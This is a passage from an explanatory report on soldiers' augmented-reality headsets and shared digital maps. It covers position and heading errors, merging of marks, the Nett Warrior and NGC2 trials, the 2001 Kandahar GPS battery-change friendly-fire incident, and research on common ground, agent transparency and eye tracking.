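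It is unknown how much time the dots add to a decision, because a programming error delayed some of the approaching soldiers by about a second and the researchers dropped their analysis of response times. If reading a row of dots took half a second, reading the rows for five marked people would take two and a half seconds, most of the time that participants spent on a whole decision. Marking five people would also clutter the view with fifty dots, each of which could change ten times a second, alongside any map symbols and positions of friendly troops. A designer could show the dots only for the person the wearer is looking at, but the headset would have to track the wearer's eyes accurately, and the wearer would have to look at each person in turn to learn which marks were doubtful.

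## How soldiers' displays are joined into one map

A soldier's display may also show marks from other soldiers. To share the bracket on the farmer, the team leader's computer calculates the farmer's map position and sends it by radio. Each receiving computer converts that position into a direction from its own wearer. Every step introduces errors, and the soldier who made the mark can see hardly any of them.

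### From one display to the next

Suppose a soldier marks a person 500 metres away. Her computer needs her position, which usually comes from a GPS receiver. In the open, the receiver is typically accurate to within about 5 metres, but near walls that reflect the satellite signals, the error can be several times larger. The computer also needs the direction she is looking, and at 500 metres each degree of error in that direction moves the mark 8.7 metres sideways.

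To place a person on the map, the system also needs the range. A laser rangefinder measures this to within a metre or two, provided the beam hits the person and not the hillside behind. Without a rangefinder, software can estimate range from how tall the person looks. If it assumes a height of 1.8 metres, it will place a farmer who is 200 metres away and has bent down to 1.2 metres at 300 metres.

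The computer then converts these measurements into map coordinates:

east = own east + range × sin(bearing)

north = own north + range × cos(bearing)

The bearing is the angle clockwise from the map's north. If an object is 500 metres away on a bearing of 30 degrees, its mark is placed 250 metres east and 433 metres north of the soldier. A compass points to magnetic north, so the computer has to apply a local correction. If the correction is three degrees wrong, every mark the soldier makes at 500 metres will be 26 metres to one side. Rounding the coordinates to shorten the message also reduces accuracy, since an eight-figure grid reference identifies only a 10-metre square.

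When the message arrives, the second soldier's computer compares the mark with those already on its map, works out the bearing from his position and draws the symbol in that direction. His own errors now add to hers. Suppose her mark is 10 metres off, his position is 5 metres off and his heading is one degree off. If these errors are independent, the symbol will typically appear about 1.6 degrees from the marked person when the second soldier is 500 metres away. Soldiers closer to the threat get a less accurate direction because the same position errors cover a wider angle at short range. At 100 metres, the symbol will typically be about 6.5 degrees off.

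The soldier who made the mark sees the symbol in the right place, even though her computer has her position and heading wrong. The computer uses the same wrong values to place the mark and to draw it, so the errors cancel as long as they stay the same. She can't tell from her display that the symbol appears over a different person on everyone else's.

### One person or two

If two soldiers mark the same person at 500 metres, the software has to decide whether it has one person or two. With a heading error of one degree and a position error of 5 metres, each mark has a typical sideways error of

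√(8.7² + 5²) ≈ 10 metres

and the two marks typically differ by

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 metres

A simple rule is to join any two marks closer together than a set limit. The table shows how often the software would join two soldiers' marks, assuming the soldiers look from much the same direction, their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and range errors are negligible. In the cases with two people being marked, each soldier has marked a different one.

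| What is really there | Joined with a 14 m limit | Joined with a 28 m limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 68% | 95% |
| Two people 10 m apart | 57% | 90% |
| Two people 20 m apart | 33% | 72% |
| Two people 50 m apart | under 1% | 6% |

With the tighter limit, one person appears as two about a third of the time, and the squad may search for a second gunman who does not exist. The looser limit removes most of these duplicates but merges nine in ten pairs of people standing 10 metres apart, so a farmer and a gunman could become a single symbol. No limit works well for such a pair, because the error is as large as the distance between them.

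Better software compares the gap with the error it expects:

normalised gap = distance between marks ÷ √(first error² + second error²)

A gap of 14 metres between marks with 10-metre errors gives a ratio of about 1, which is typical of two marks for the same person. The same gap between marks with 2-metre errors gives about 5, which almost certainly means two people. But the software can make this comparison only if each message includes the mark's likely error, and the message in the village included only a position, a label and a time. Repeated marks also help, because two people will eventually walk in different directions.

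Joining marks correctly makes the map more accurate. The average of two independent marks with 10-metre errors is typically 7 metres off. But if both computers use the same wrong compass correction, both marks will be off to the same side. They will be close together, but averaging them will not remove this shared error.

### Stale marks and repeated reports

A mark on the map shows where someone was when last observed. A person running at 3 metres a second is 15 metres from a mark that is five seconds old, and after a minute he could be anywhere within 180 metres of it. Software can fade an old mark, surround it with a growing circle or move it along the person's last known course. Moving it makes the error worse if he has turned back. Software can also delete old marks, but this could remove a sniper who has not moved for 20 minutes and is still a threat.

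The shared map may also count one observation twice. Suppose a soldier behind the building sees the red symbol, glimpses a figure near the wall and marks an armed man too. The weaker detector in the earlier village example has a hit rate 18 times its false-alarm rate, and a single "armed" label from it has a 15% chance of being right (odds of 18 to 99). If software counts the soldier's mark as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 18 again, raising the chance to 77% (324 to 99), although nobody has learned anything new.

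If each report keeps an identity number, software can discard copies of it. This does not catch a repeated report that a soldier passes on by voice or enters as his own. Even two separate observations may be weaker evidence than they seem, because two headsets running the same neural network could both mistake a spade for a rifle.

A shared label also omits the reasons for doubting it. The team leader saw a grainy figure bending over, while a company commander two kilometres away sees a red symbol identical to one that a sniper team confirmed after watching for an hour. The commander may reasonably assume somebody has checked it. If he includes it in his orders, the squad will receive its own mistake back as intelligence. He could judge the symbol better if it came with a record of who made it, with which sensor, and whether a person confirmed it.

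Sharing the image would help more, but it needs a connection that can carry video. *IVAS allows maximum mission awareness in-transit* (Bacon, 2022) describes a 2021 test in which soldiers riding in a Bradley armoured vehicle used their headsets to see the feeds from its three sensors, so each of them could judge the scene for themselves.

### Nett Warrior

Nett Warrior, the US Army's existing shared map for infantry, runs on a smartphone that a leader straps to the chest and connects to a radio by cable. PEO Soldier's *Nett Warrior (NW)* describes commercial devices running the Tactical Assault Kit, a family of map applications. DOT&E's *Nett Warrior Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015) has the best public figures on how well Nett Warrior works. In 2014, a cavalry unit with vehicles used the system in the Texas desert, and a light infantry company used it on foot in dense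 Louisiana forest.

Each device broadcast its wearer's position every 30 seconds or every 10 metres of movement. Leaders could also place marks on the map. Most of these were "chemlights", coloured icons named after the glow sticks that soldiers use to mark cleared buildings. The Army wanted leaders to see at least 90% of both positions and marks.

| Share of messages that arrived | Cavalry with vehicles | Infantry on foot |
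|---|---|---|
| Positions, within a unit | 95% | 87% |
| Positions, between units | 88% | 44% |
| Marks, within a unit | 95% | 95% |
| Marks, between units | 49% | 63% |

The infantry's weak point was a larger radio that linked the platoons. DOT&E could not determine why it failed, but suggested that trees and hills blocked the signal, that soldiers did not always restart the relay function after a reboot, and that they sometimes fitted the wrong antenna.

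Position updates were not lost at random. If they had been, a 44% success rate would have meant that a neighbouring platoon received a walking leader's position about every 23 metres instead of every 10. But in one attack, the leader of 2nd Platoon could see everyone he was supposed to see except the leader of 3rd Platoon, who was missing throughout.

Even with a 95% success rate for messages, a deleted mark can remain on some soldiers' displays. Thirteen leaders in each infantry platoon carried the device. If one of them sent a single message deleting a mark, and each of the other 12 had an independent 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all 12 would receive it would be only 54%. Nearly half the time, at least one leader would still see the red symbol on the wall. Resending the deletion until every device acknowledges it would help, but it would add radio traffic.

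The cavalry's chemlights reached only the platoon that made them, because the vehicle network could not carry that type of message. Two neighbouring platoons could therefore be looking at different maps, each believing its own was the common picture. The system also created false information without any human mistake. Across the two phases, Nett Warrior and the linked vehicle system sent 1,482 emergency "mayday" messages without their operators' knowledge, and two software patches failed to fix the fault. Soldiers who have seen dozens of false maydays may well ignore a real one.

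### When an enemy jams the signals

GPS signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can jam them. The soldier's device then has to keep the last known position or estimate movement from its motion sensors, with an error that grows as the soldier walks. Spoofing, in which a transmitter imitates the satellites, is harder to notice because the receiver keeps reporting a position. If a spoofer shifts a soldier's position by 200 metres, every mark she makes appears 200 metres out of place on other displays but still looks right on hers.

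Jamming the radios stops new marks from arriving, but the old ones stay on the screen. Unless the display shows each symbol's age, a frozen map looks the same as a map of a quiet sector. Groups that are cut off may also keep changing their own copies of the map, which the software has to reconcile when the link returns.

DOT&E judged that Nett Warrior was "not survivable" under electronic warfare, and that its radio, though not the phone, was vulnerable to cyber-attack. The current system uses different radios, so those findings may not apply to it. Even with better links, radio transmissions can also draw attacks. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, notes that in Ukraine even the smallest signals can do so within minutes. Thirteen stationary leaders, each reporting every 30 seconds, would make 1,560 transmissions an hour. If they stopped transmitting,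 their positions on everyone else's map would be out of date as soon as they moved.

### Lattice and Next Generation Command and Control

Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and sharing the results, is meant to replace much of this arrangement. Frag Out! Magazine's *Kägwerks & Anduril Deliver Next-Generation Soldier Borne Mission Command*, a company announcement, describes a body-worn hub from Nett Warrior's supplier that runs Lattice and connects several makes of mesh radio. In a mesh, every radio relays messages for the others, so a mark can travel around a hill that blocks the direct path. Each relay adds some delay, and the same message may arrive by two routes. Munoz writes in *Special Report* that L3Harris also planned to have a prototype linking its fused night-vision goggle to Lattice ready for summer 2026.

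Lattice is also part of the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace. NGC2 has four layers: radios and satellite links, computers, data, and applications. The Army announced in June 2026 that Anduril would lead the data layer, using Lattice together with software from Palantir and Raft (*Army and industry align on common data baseline*). A common data layer could decide once for everybody whether two marks are the same person, instead of each device deciding separately, but any mistake would then be shared by everybody.

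The largest test took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. It lasted 10 days and involved some 10,000 participants (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Computers generated some of the forces on both sides (DVIDS, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*). Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use it. Officials told Lawrence that some of the hardware also had trouble in the heat.

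The division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized" in DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an Army statement. The statement also credits NGC2 with shortening the time from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figures for how many marks arrived, how late they were or how far they lay from the true positions. The Army's announcement about another exercise, which had tested the network under cyber and electromagnetic attack in May, gives no such figures either. The public record for NGC2 is therefore thinner than the one for Nett Warrior in 2014, although much more now depends on the marks. In the Lightning Surge 2 exercise in early 2026, soldiers used a Lockheed Martin version to pass targeting data to rocket launchers and howitzers, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin, Army Demonstrates NGC2 Prototype*.

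The Army is already issuing the radio and computer layers to III Armored Corps, and was due to start issuing software for all four layers to I Corps in October 2026. Its tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that congressional auditors found no detailed schedule or estimate of lifetime cost. The head of the formation responsible for fielding told Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, that the pace will depend on the money available.

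### Who can change the map

Soldiers can trust a shared map only as far as the system controls who can read and alter it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reports that on 5 September 2025 an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the NGC2 prototype should be treated as "very high risk". "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment.

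Because the log is missing, nobody could trace a change to a shared mark, such as an intruder or a careless user moving the red symbol from the wall to a friendly position.

Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army rank and mitigate the flaws. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Officials told Axios that by the July 2026 exercise, every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before use, and that monitoring tools had isolated one application that behaved oddly while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These measures improve on what the memo described, but they come from the Army's own account, and they address suspicious software more than an authorised user who enters a false mark.

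### Whether a team needs the same picture

The Nett Warrior test provides some evidence on whether a shared map improves a team's performance. The cavalry accomplished all 14 of its missions and the infantry 10 of 12. Leaders liked the system, and 88% of the leaders on foot said it improved their awareness of what was happening in and between their platoons. But the test did not include similar units without the system, so we can't tell how many missions these units would have accomplished without it. The leaders' opinions are also uncertain evidence, because only 55% of the friendly positions they should have seen reached their screens.

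The evidence that a shared map prevents friendly fire is weaker still. One of the infantry's two failures was a friendly-fire incident, and the other was the capture of the wrong man. DOT&E concluded that Nett Warrior caused neither, but the device did not prevent them. Only leaders carried it, so most soldiers in a platoon of about 40 did not appear on the map, and a soldier who assumed an unmarked figure was an enemy could easily have shot a friend. Leaders in contact with the enemy also stopped looking at their screens and relied on voice radio, explaining, "We don't text and drive." A shared map may help more by keeping units apart beforehand than when a soldier is aiming.

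Leaders away from the fighting used the map to follow what they heard on the radio. That division of labour is relevant to a dispute about what team members need to have in common. In Endsley's account of shared awareness, members must have the same correct understanding of whatever they all need to know. Neville Stanton, a British human-factors researcher, and his colleagues have argued since 2006 that awareness is distributed across a team and its equipment. In their view, each member holds a different part, shaped by their job. The parts must be compatible but need not be identical, and the right part must reach the right person in time.

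The two views lead to different tests and designs. Endsley would quiz soldiers one at a time, while Stanton would trace who told what to whom, and when. A designer following Stanton might send the machine gunner only the marks in his sector, which would also reduce clutter. A designer following Endsley would first work out which facts everybody needs, then make sure each person had understood them.

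Endsley, like Stanton, does not require teammates to have identical pictures, so their accounts are closer than they may seem. The harder case is when teammates hold pieces of knowledge that nobody has put together. Suppose the team leader knows that farmers open the channels before sunrise, and a soldier behind the building knows only that the map shows an armed man. On Stanton's account, the squad has the knowledge it needs but failed to pass it on, while on Endsley's, the soldier lacks awareness that his task requires. Stanton's account fits the way leaders used Nett Warrior to run a company over several hours. Endsley's test is safer for a decision to fire, because the soldier behind the building cannot act on what only the team leader knows.

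## What the soldier and the machine can know of each other

The team leader knew something that the soldier behind the building didn't, and she could have told him in one sentence. She can't tell the software she wears in the same way, because it has no way to store most of what she would say. In this section, saying that software "knows" something means only that it stores the data and that the data affect what it does.

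### One shepherd, two pictures

In another invented example, a soldier looking down from a hillside at dusk sees a pale upright figure in her thermal view, 250 metres away. The software labels it "person, 0.62, carrying long object". That morning she met a shepherd with a crook who had lost two ewes, and she thinks she recognises his limp. The table sets out what information the soldier and the software each have at Endsley's three levels.

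| Level | Soldier | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A man with a limp and a stick | A warm patch about 40 pixels high, its bearing, and the time of each frame |
| Comprehension | The shepherd from this morning, looking for his ewes | The labels "person" (0.62) and "carrying long object" |
| Projection | He will follow the stream and reach the squad's path in about ten minutes | A position half a second ahead, 0.6 metres along his present course |

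The software measures the figure's bearing more exactly than the soldier can, records when the figure first appeared, and works as well in the sixth hour as in the first. She might also be wrong that the figure is the shepherd, since other men limp and having met him makes her more likely to see him in a blurred shape. The software's label, "person carrying a long object," isn't biased by that meeting, but it can't show whether she is right because it would also fit a man with a rifle.

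She is unsure whether the man is harmless, and she might also misread the score of 0.62 as doubt about that. The score concerns whether the warm patch is a person at all, which she does not doubt. Perhaps it is low because a rock hides his legs, but the display does not show the reason.

A better detector might not help much. At this distance, the thermal sensor described earlier would resolve about 2.6 cycles across the width of whatever he is carrying, enough to show that he is holding something but not what class of object it is. A more specific label would have to come from outside the image, such as from the conversation that morning.

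### Common ground

Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied language, used "common ground" for what people in a conversation take each other to know. For a fact to be common ground between two people, both must know it, and each must have reason to think that the other knows it and thinks the same of them. If two soldiers met the shepherd together, one can radio the other "it's the shepherd" without explaining who that is. She would explain it to a third soldier, who was on guard at the time, because she remembers that he was not there.

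*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) then applied them to software. According to Klein and colleagues, people who work together must agree to do so, be able to predict and direct one another, and have common ground. Their agreement includes an expectation that they will repair any misunderstandings they find.

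Their example of missing common ground comes from an Army exercise. Somebody entered a critical event on the large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it. He did an aide's job and telephoned or called over to check, because the technology did not show whether the staff member had seen the event. Soldiers say "roger that" to confirm to each other that they have received a message.

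A headset leaves the same gap between delivering a mark and knowing that the soldier has understood it. A mark may reach a soldier's device without being displayed, seen or understood, and the Nett Warrior test counted only whether marks reached the device. Designers could add a button for acknowledging marks, but a soldier who pressed it just to clear his view would send the same signal as one who had understood.

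The gap is wider with the detector. Even if the soldier's camera had filmed her whole conversation with the shepherd, nothing would connect that film to the warm patch in the evening. Engineers could let her tag the man and have a second program look for him later, but that program would have little to compare between a daylight image of his face at three metres and a warm figure 40 pixels high at dusk.

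Predictability ought to be easier, since a detector with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same image, but the image keeps changing. If the engineers set the threshold at 0.60 and the shepherd's score drops from 0.62 to 0.58 when he turns sideways, the bracket vanishes. The soldier might conclude that the shepherd has gone, or that the software has reclassified him as harmless. Klein, Woods and colleagues cite airline pilots who wondered what their cockpit automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also note that software which adapts to its user may become harder to predict, so a detector that learned each wearer's habits would not necessarily suit her better.

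The headset, in turn, can predict where her head will point a few hundredths of a second from now, but not that she will walk down and help the man look for his sheep.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, regard two properties as basic: users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Deleting a mark is a crude form of redirection. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe a better one, in which people set policies that limit what software may do without changing its code. A squad leader might set a policy that the software attach no weapon labels beyond 190 metres, because past that distance the example sensor doesn't supply enough detail to tell a weapon from a tool. This rule would remove many false labels and some true ones, and everybody in the squad could understand it. An order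 to ignore the shepherd is harder to turn into a rule, because the detector has no class for shepherds.

Worn systems seem weakest at repairing misunderstandings. When a person says "no, the man by the other wall", the listener usually corrects the mistake within seconds and does not repeat it. But if the soldier deletes the bracket on the shepherd, the detector can draw a new one in the next frame, a thirtieth of a second later. Engineers can prevent that by suppressing the whole track, but when the shepherd passes behind a rock, the tracker may lose him and start a new track, which brings the bracket back.

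Software could at least warn her when it is close to failing. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit and returns control of an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Similarly, as the ground warms to the temperature of people's clothes, a headset might keep drawing brackets around the few people it can still detect, with no sign that it may be missing others. It could measure the falling contrast and display "people may be unmarked". Timing the warning is difficult because a fixed threshold tends to trigger it too early or too late.

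All of this takes time. If eight soldiers each spent two seconds acknowledging every mark by voice, 30 marks an hour would occupy the radio channel for eight minutes of every hour. Klein, Woods and colleagues consider it one of a team member's duties to keep such burdens low.

They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make. At best, some software might one day take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting words too literally and missing nuance. Language models have since weakened the part of that judgement about words. A soldier could now tell a worn assistant about the shepherd and receive a sensible reply. But if the assistant and the detector are separate programs, telling the assistant won't affect the detector's next bracket unless engineers have connected the two. Without that connection, the polite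 reply might well lead her to believe, wrongly, that she had repaired the misunderstanding.

### The battery change of December 2001

An accident involving a much simpler device shows what can happen when nothing shows a soldier that his equipment holds different information from his own. On 5 December 2001, at a village north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, a US Air Force controller working with Army Special Forces called for an air strike on a Taliban position, but the 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb hit his own side.

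The day after the bombing, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld listed the possibilities. As CNN (2001) reported, he said the coordinates could have been wrong from the start, or somebody could have sent or received them incorrectly. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report, gives the fullest account of what went wrong:

1. The controller used a handheld GPS receiver, the Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver or "plugger", to calculate the Taliban's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet.
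2. A B-52 bomber then approached, and its crew needed the position in decimal degrees. He did a second calculation and recorded the result.
3. The receiver's battery died, and he replaced it.
4. The receiver came back on displaying its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. He did not realise this and gave those coordinates to the bomber.

The coordinates on the screen correctly gave the controller's own position, but he took them for the target's. They would also have looked plausible. If the Taliban were two kilometres away, the two latitudes could differ by at most 0.018 degrees, so the wrong reading would match the right one to the first decimal place or two. The change from minutes and seconds to decimal degrees probably removed another check, because someone who has just read out 50 minutes and 24 seconds will not easily notice that the decimal should begin with .84.

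Reading the coordinates back would not have helped. A read-back catches the second and third of Rumsfeld's possibilities, in which the message changes on the way, but not the first, in which the bomber crew would have repeated the wrong coordinates correctly and the controller would have confirmed them.

Three American soldiers died. Loeb reports five Afghan deaths, and the Pentagon first announced six, but the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* puts the number at about 25, based partly on accounts from a bodyguard who was there and a brother of Hamid Karzai. Flying glass cut Karzai's face. The Green Berets were protecting him, and he became Afghanistan's interim leader that day.

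The account of the battery comes from anonymous officials, and Loeb cites only one. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the error to a battery change, but its sources may not be independent of his, and the military had not released its investigation when either report appeared. According to *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, a later retelling in Time, the receiver itself sent the aim point to the bomber. In both earlier accounts the controller passed it on, so a person read the wrong number and had a chance to question it.

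The official Loeb quoted called it an understandable mistake under stress and said the services had a training problem. That is fair, but it makes the soldier solely responsible for establishing common ground. The receiver already had the data to show "OWN POSITION" in large letters, or to show that the displayed point was at zero distance from the user, and neither fix requires machine intelligence.

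The designers of its successor do not seem to have taken this lesson very far. Hebeler, McKneely and Rigsbee (2012), in *The Application of Human-Systems Integration*, interviewed 99 service members, 17 of them infantry, about military navigation devices. Many complained that the newer receiver was bulky and hard to use, and most users did not know everything it could do. Hebeler and colleagues say the developers had not adequately considered its users. They were not investigating the bombing, but their findings are a reason not to rely on training alone. A worn system has far more settings than the plugger, and it too will restart when somebody changes the battery.

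### Showing what the software is doing

The usual remedy is to make software more transparent. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known scheme in 2014, borrowing its structure from Endsley. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes three levels of information that an intelligent agent (software or a robot that pursues a task) can give its operator. Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 the outcomes it projects.

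For the shepherd, the display might read "tracking one figure, thermal camera only" at Level 1. At Level 2 it might add "upright shape, legs hidden", which would explain the 0.62. At Level 3 it might predict that the tracker will lose him behind the rocks in 20 seconds, so the soldier would know why the bracket vanished.

Level 2 is the hardest to supply accurately. A planning program that compares routes can list the fuel and time for each one. A neural network, by contrast, produces its score from millions of multiplications, and a second calculation has to turn them into a phrase such as "legs hidden". This phrase may sound right without describing what affected the score.

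*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* tested the scheme with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle from a computer. For each mission, an agent offered a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Every participant did 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because it did not account for outside information, much as the detector does not account for the meeting with the shepherd.

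A participant who always accepted the first choice would therefore have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to recognise when their own information should overrule the agent's. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* reports that their performance improved as the display showed more of the agent's reasoning and projections. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

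*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of displays built on the same model, also reports that the benefits can come without more workload. Trust increased with transparency only up to a point, and showing the agent's uncertainty as well did not raise it further. This is reasonable, because an operator who learns that an agent is uncertain has no reason to trust it more.

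These results seem to conflict with Gardony's 2024 experiment, in which a bar or dots showing the software's threat estimate made soldiers wrong more often when they called a distant man an enemy. The most likely explanation is that the vehicle operators could check the agent against information it had not used, and the display let them see where that information was missing. Gardony's soldiers had only a blurred view of the same man and about three seconds. Transparency should therefore help the soldier who met the shepherd, and so knows something the software does not, more than the one who arrived that afternoon.

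The finding on workload may not apply to soldiers on foot either, because a soldier crossing a stream cannot read a paragraph the way an operator at a desk can while the vehicles wait. Chen's group did apply the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that accompanies an infantry squad. But a squad would still need a display it could take in at a glance, and reducing the robot's reasoning to a few icons leaves out much of what made that reasoning useful.

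### What software can infer from the wearer's eyes

Transparency gives the soldier information about the machine. Engineers also want software to estimate what the soldier has noticed, so that it could brighten a bracket she has missed and otherwise leave her alone. In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual tests of awareness cannot provide this estimate, because they either interrupt the task or fail to follow awareness as it changes from moment to moment. They have released a dataset for developing automatic measures of awareness in people who work with robots remotely, and know of no earlier public dataset suited to this purpose.

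Eye tracking is the obvious first step in working out what a soldier is looking at. Small cameras in the glasses film the pupils, and software combines the direction of the eyes with that of the head to identify what lies in the line of sight. The eyes rest on one place for roughly a quarter of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to another. An error of one degree in the estimated gaze amounts to 4.4 metres at a distance of 250 metres, so the software could easily record that the soldier looked at the shepherd when she was looking at a rock beside him.

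Even perfect tracking would show only where she looked, which doesn't establish whether she noticed what was there. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and hid a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. Twenty did not report it, and 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Their attention was on finding growths, and a soldier checking brackets could miss an unmarked man in the same way.

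Jonathan Touryan, a neuroscientist at the Army Research Laboratory, leads Tactical Awareness via Collective Knowledge (TACK), a project that tries to distinguish what people notice from what they merely look at. It grew out of a decade of Army research on brain activity and eye movements. According to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers train tech tools based on Soldier sensory data* (2021), TACK's tools record people's gaze, pupil size, breathing, heart activity and electrical brain activity. The project aims to measure, predict and improve squads' shared awareness, including in squads that work with robots.

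The tools put all the recordings on one clock. The eyes move about three times a second, so if the brain recording ran 300 milliseconds behind the eye tracker, the software would attach each brain response to the object the soldier looked at next.

Touryan told The National Interest, in *The U.S. Army Wants to Merge AI and the Human Brain*, that when the eye catches something of interest, the brain produces an electrical response that sensors can pick up. Gaze shows where the person was looking, and the brain response suggests that what they saw mattered to them. The Army's researchers have used such recordings to build what they call a human-interest detector. If three members of a squad responded to the same doorway, software could mark it for the others without anybody pressing a button.

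A response of this kind would be better evidence of perception than gaze alone, but it would be little evidence of comprehension, because the shepherd and a gunman would both interest the soldier. A mark based on it would mean only that somebody had noticed something there, but other soldiers might well take it for a warning.

Bodily signals are ambiguous too. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in the dark, and the heart beats faster on a hill whether or not the soldier is alarmed. Russell Cohen Hoffing, who works on TACK, told the Army's writer that pupil size without meaningful analysis is just a number of millimetres. Muscles in the jaw and neck also produce electrical signals that can swamp those of the brain, and this problem becomes serious when the soldier is marching rather than sitting.

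The Army's article gives no figures for how accurate the estimates are. It describes work in simulations and lists measures of mental workload as still to be built. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, credit the laboratory with long experience in inferring people's states from such signals. They add that one of its facilities could collect data from two seven-person crews at once, a scale they have not seen elsewhere.

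A civilian study offers better evidence about augmented reality. I3T Lab's *New Publication* (2025), from a group at Duke University, describes 30 volunteers who gave CPR in simulated emergencies while a headset guided them. Those who lost awareness of their surroundings spent more time looking at the virtual content. Attentional tunnelling could explain this, but so could struggling volunteers turning to the guidance for help. The group then trained a neural network to estimate awareness from patterns of eye movement, and it was right 83% of the time.

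Whether 83% is good enough depends on how often people miss things. Suppose a soldier overlooks 10 of every 100 marks, and the software correctly identifies 83% of the marks she noticed and 83% of those she overlooked. It would alert her to about 8 of the 10 she overlooked, but also to about 15 she had already seen. About two-thirds of the alerts would therefore pull her attention back to marks she had finished with.

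### Measuring an overlap between a person and software

Both of these recent studies estimate how much the person knows about the situation, but not how closely that knowledge matches what the software has stored. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report from a committee that Endsley chaired, applies her definitions of team awareness to teams that include AI, so that each member, human or not, needs the awareness its own responsibilities require.

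A tester could try to extend the method that Saner and colleagues used for pairs of people. For the shepherd, the list might contain six questions: where the figure is, whether it is a person, whether he is carrying anything, what it is, who he is and where he will go next. If the soldier answers all six correctly and the software only the first three, they share three of the six facts.

The result depends heavily on who writes the list. A tester who asked only about things the software can output would find agreement on all three, and could report that soldier and machine agree completely. A manufacturer would have an obvious interest in using that shorter list.

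The committee's definition suggests that a fair choice starts with the software's job. If the software only points out warm human shapes, it needs the first two facts, and lacking information about the shepherd is not a defect. If it recommends which people the squad should treat as hostile, it needs all six facts and the orders on when to use force. Software with a larger role must therefore share more with the soldier, even if the detector itself has not changed.

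Agreement on all six would not be enough for common ground. The soldier would also need to know which facts the software had, and the software would need to estimate which facts she had. Displays built on Chen's model address the first need and gaze tracking addresses the second, so researchers could in principle test them together.

### Teammate or tool

The dispute over whether to call such software a teammate is partly about what designers should aim for. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, belongs to a line of research that aims to make machines work less like tools and more like teammates. The paper emphasizes interdependence, meaning that designers should work out how person and machine depend on each other as well as how to divide the work between them.

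The 2022 National Academies report says an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can function interdependently with the other members. This is a fairly low bar, because the definition concerns what a system does and does not require it to understand anything. The report is also mainly about a different setting from a squad. It considers AI that would help headquarters process data, plan missions and predict targets across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

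By that standard, the detector on the hillside has a role, since it marks people and the soldier's search depends on it. The detector depends on her only to point the camera. It is a stretch to say that it has "responsibility". If the bracket leads her to shoot the shepherd, an inquiry can question her, her commander and the engineers, but it can only test the detector.

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, has long argued that designers should stop comparing machines to teammates and build powerful tools that people control. He thinks the comparison encourages designers to imitate people, when machines are most useful for what people cannot do, and makes it less clear who is responsible. Clark's ideas suggest another objection. Teammates share an intention and each knows that the other shares it, but a detector computes the same score whether the squad has come to arrest the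 shepherd or to buy food from him.

Calling the headset a teammate may also change what soldiers expect of it. A human teammate who saw a second man in the ditch would mention it, so a teammate's silence is reassuring, but soldiers don't expect binoculars to warn them. A soldier who thinks of the headset as a teammate might search less carefully where it shows no brackets. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving two groups the same software, calling it a teammate for one and a tool for the other, and counting the unmarked threats each group misses.

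People who favour the word "teammate" argue, reasonably, that "tool" can excuse bad design. A tool's maker can blame the user for not knowing how it works, as Loeb's official did with the plugger. Those who demand a team player want a device that makes its state plain and accepts correction. The controller in Afghanistan needed that, and a receiver could have provided it without anyone calling it a teammate. "Tool" seems the more accurate word for today's detectors, but the demands researchers make of a teammate are a better guide to building them.

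## What field trials of army headsets have shown

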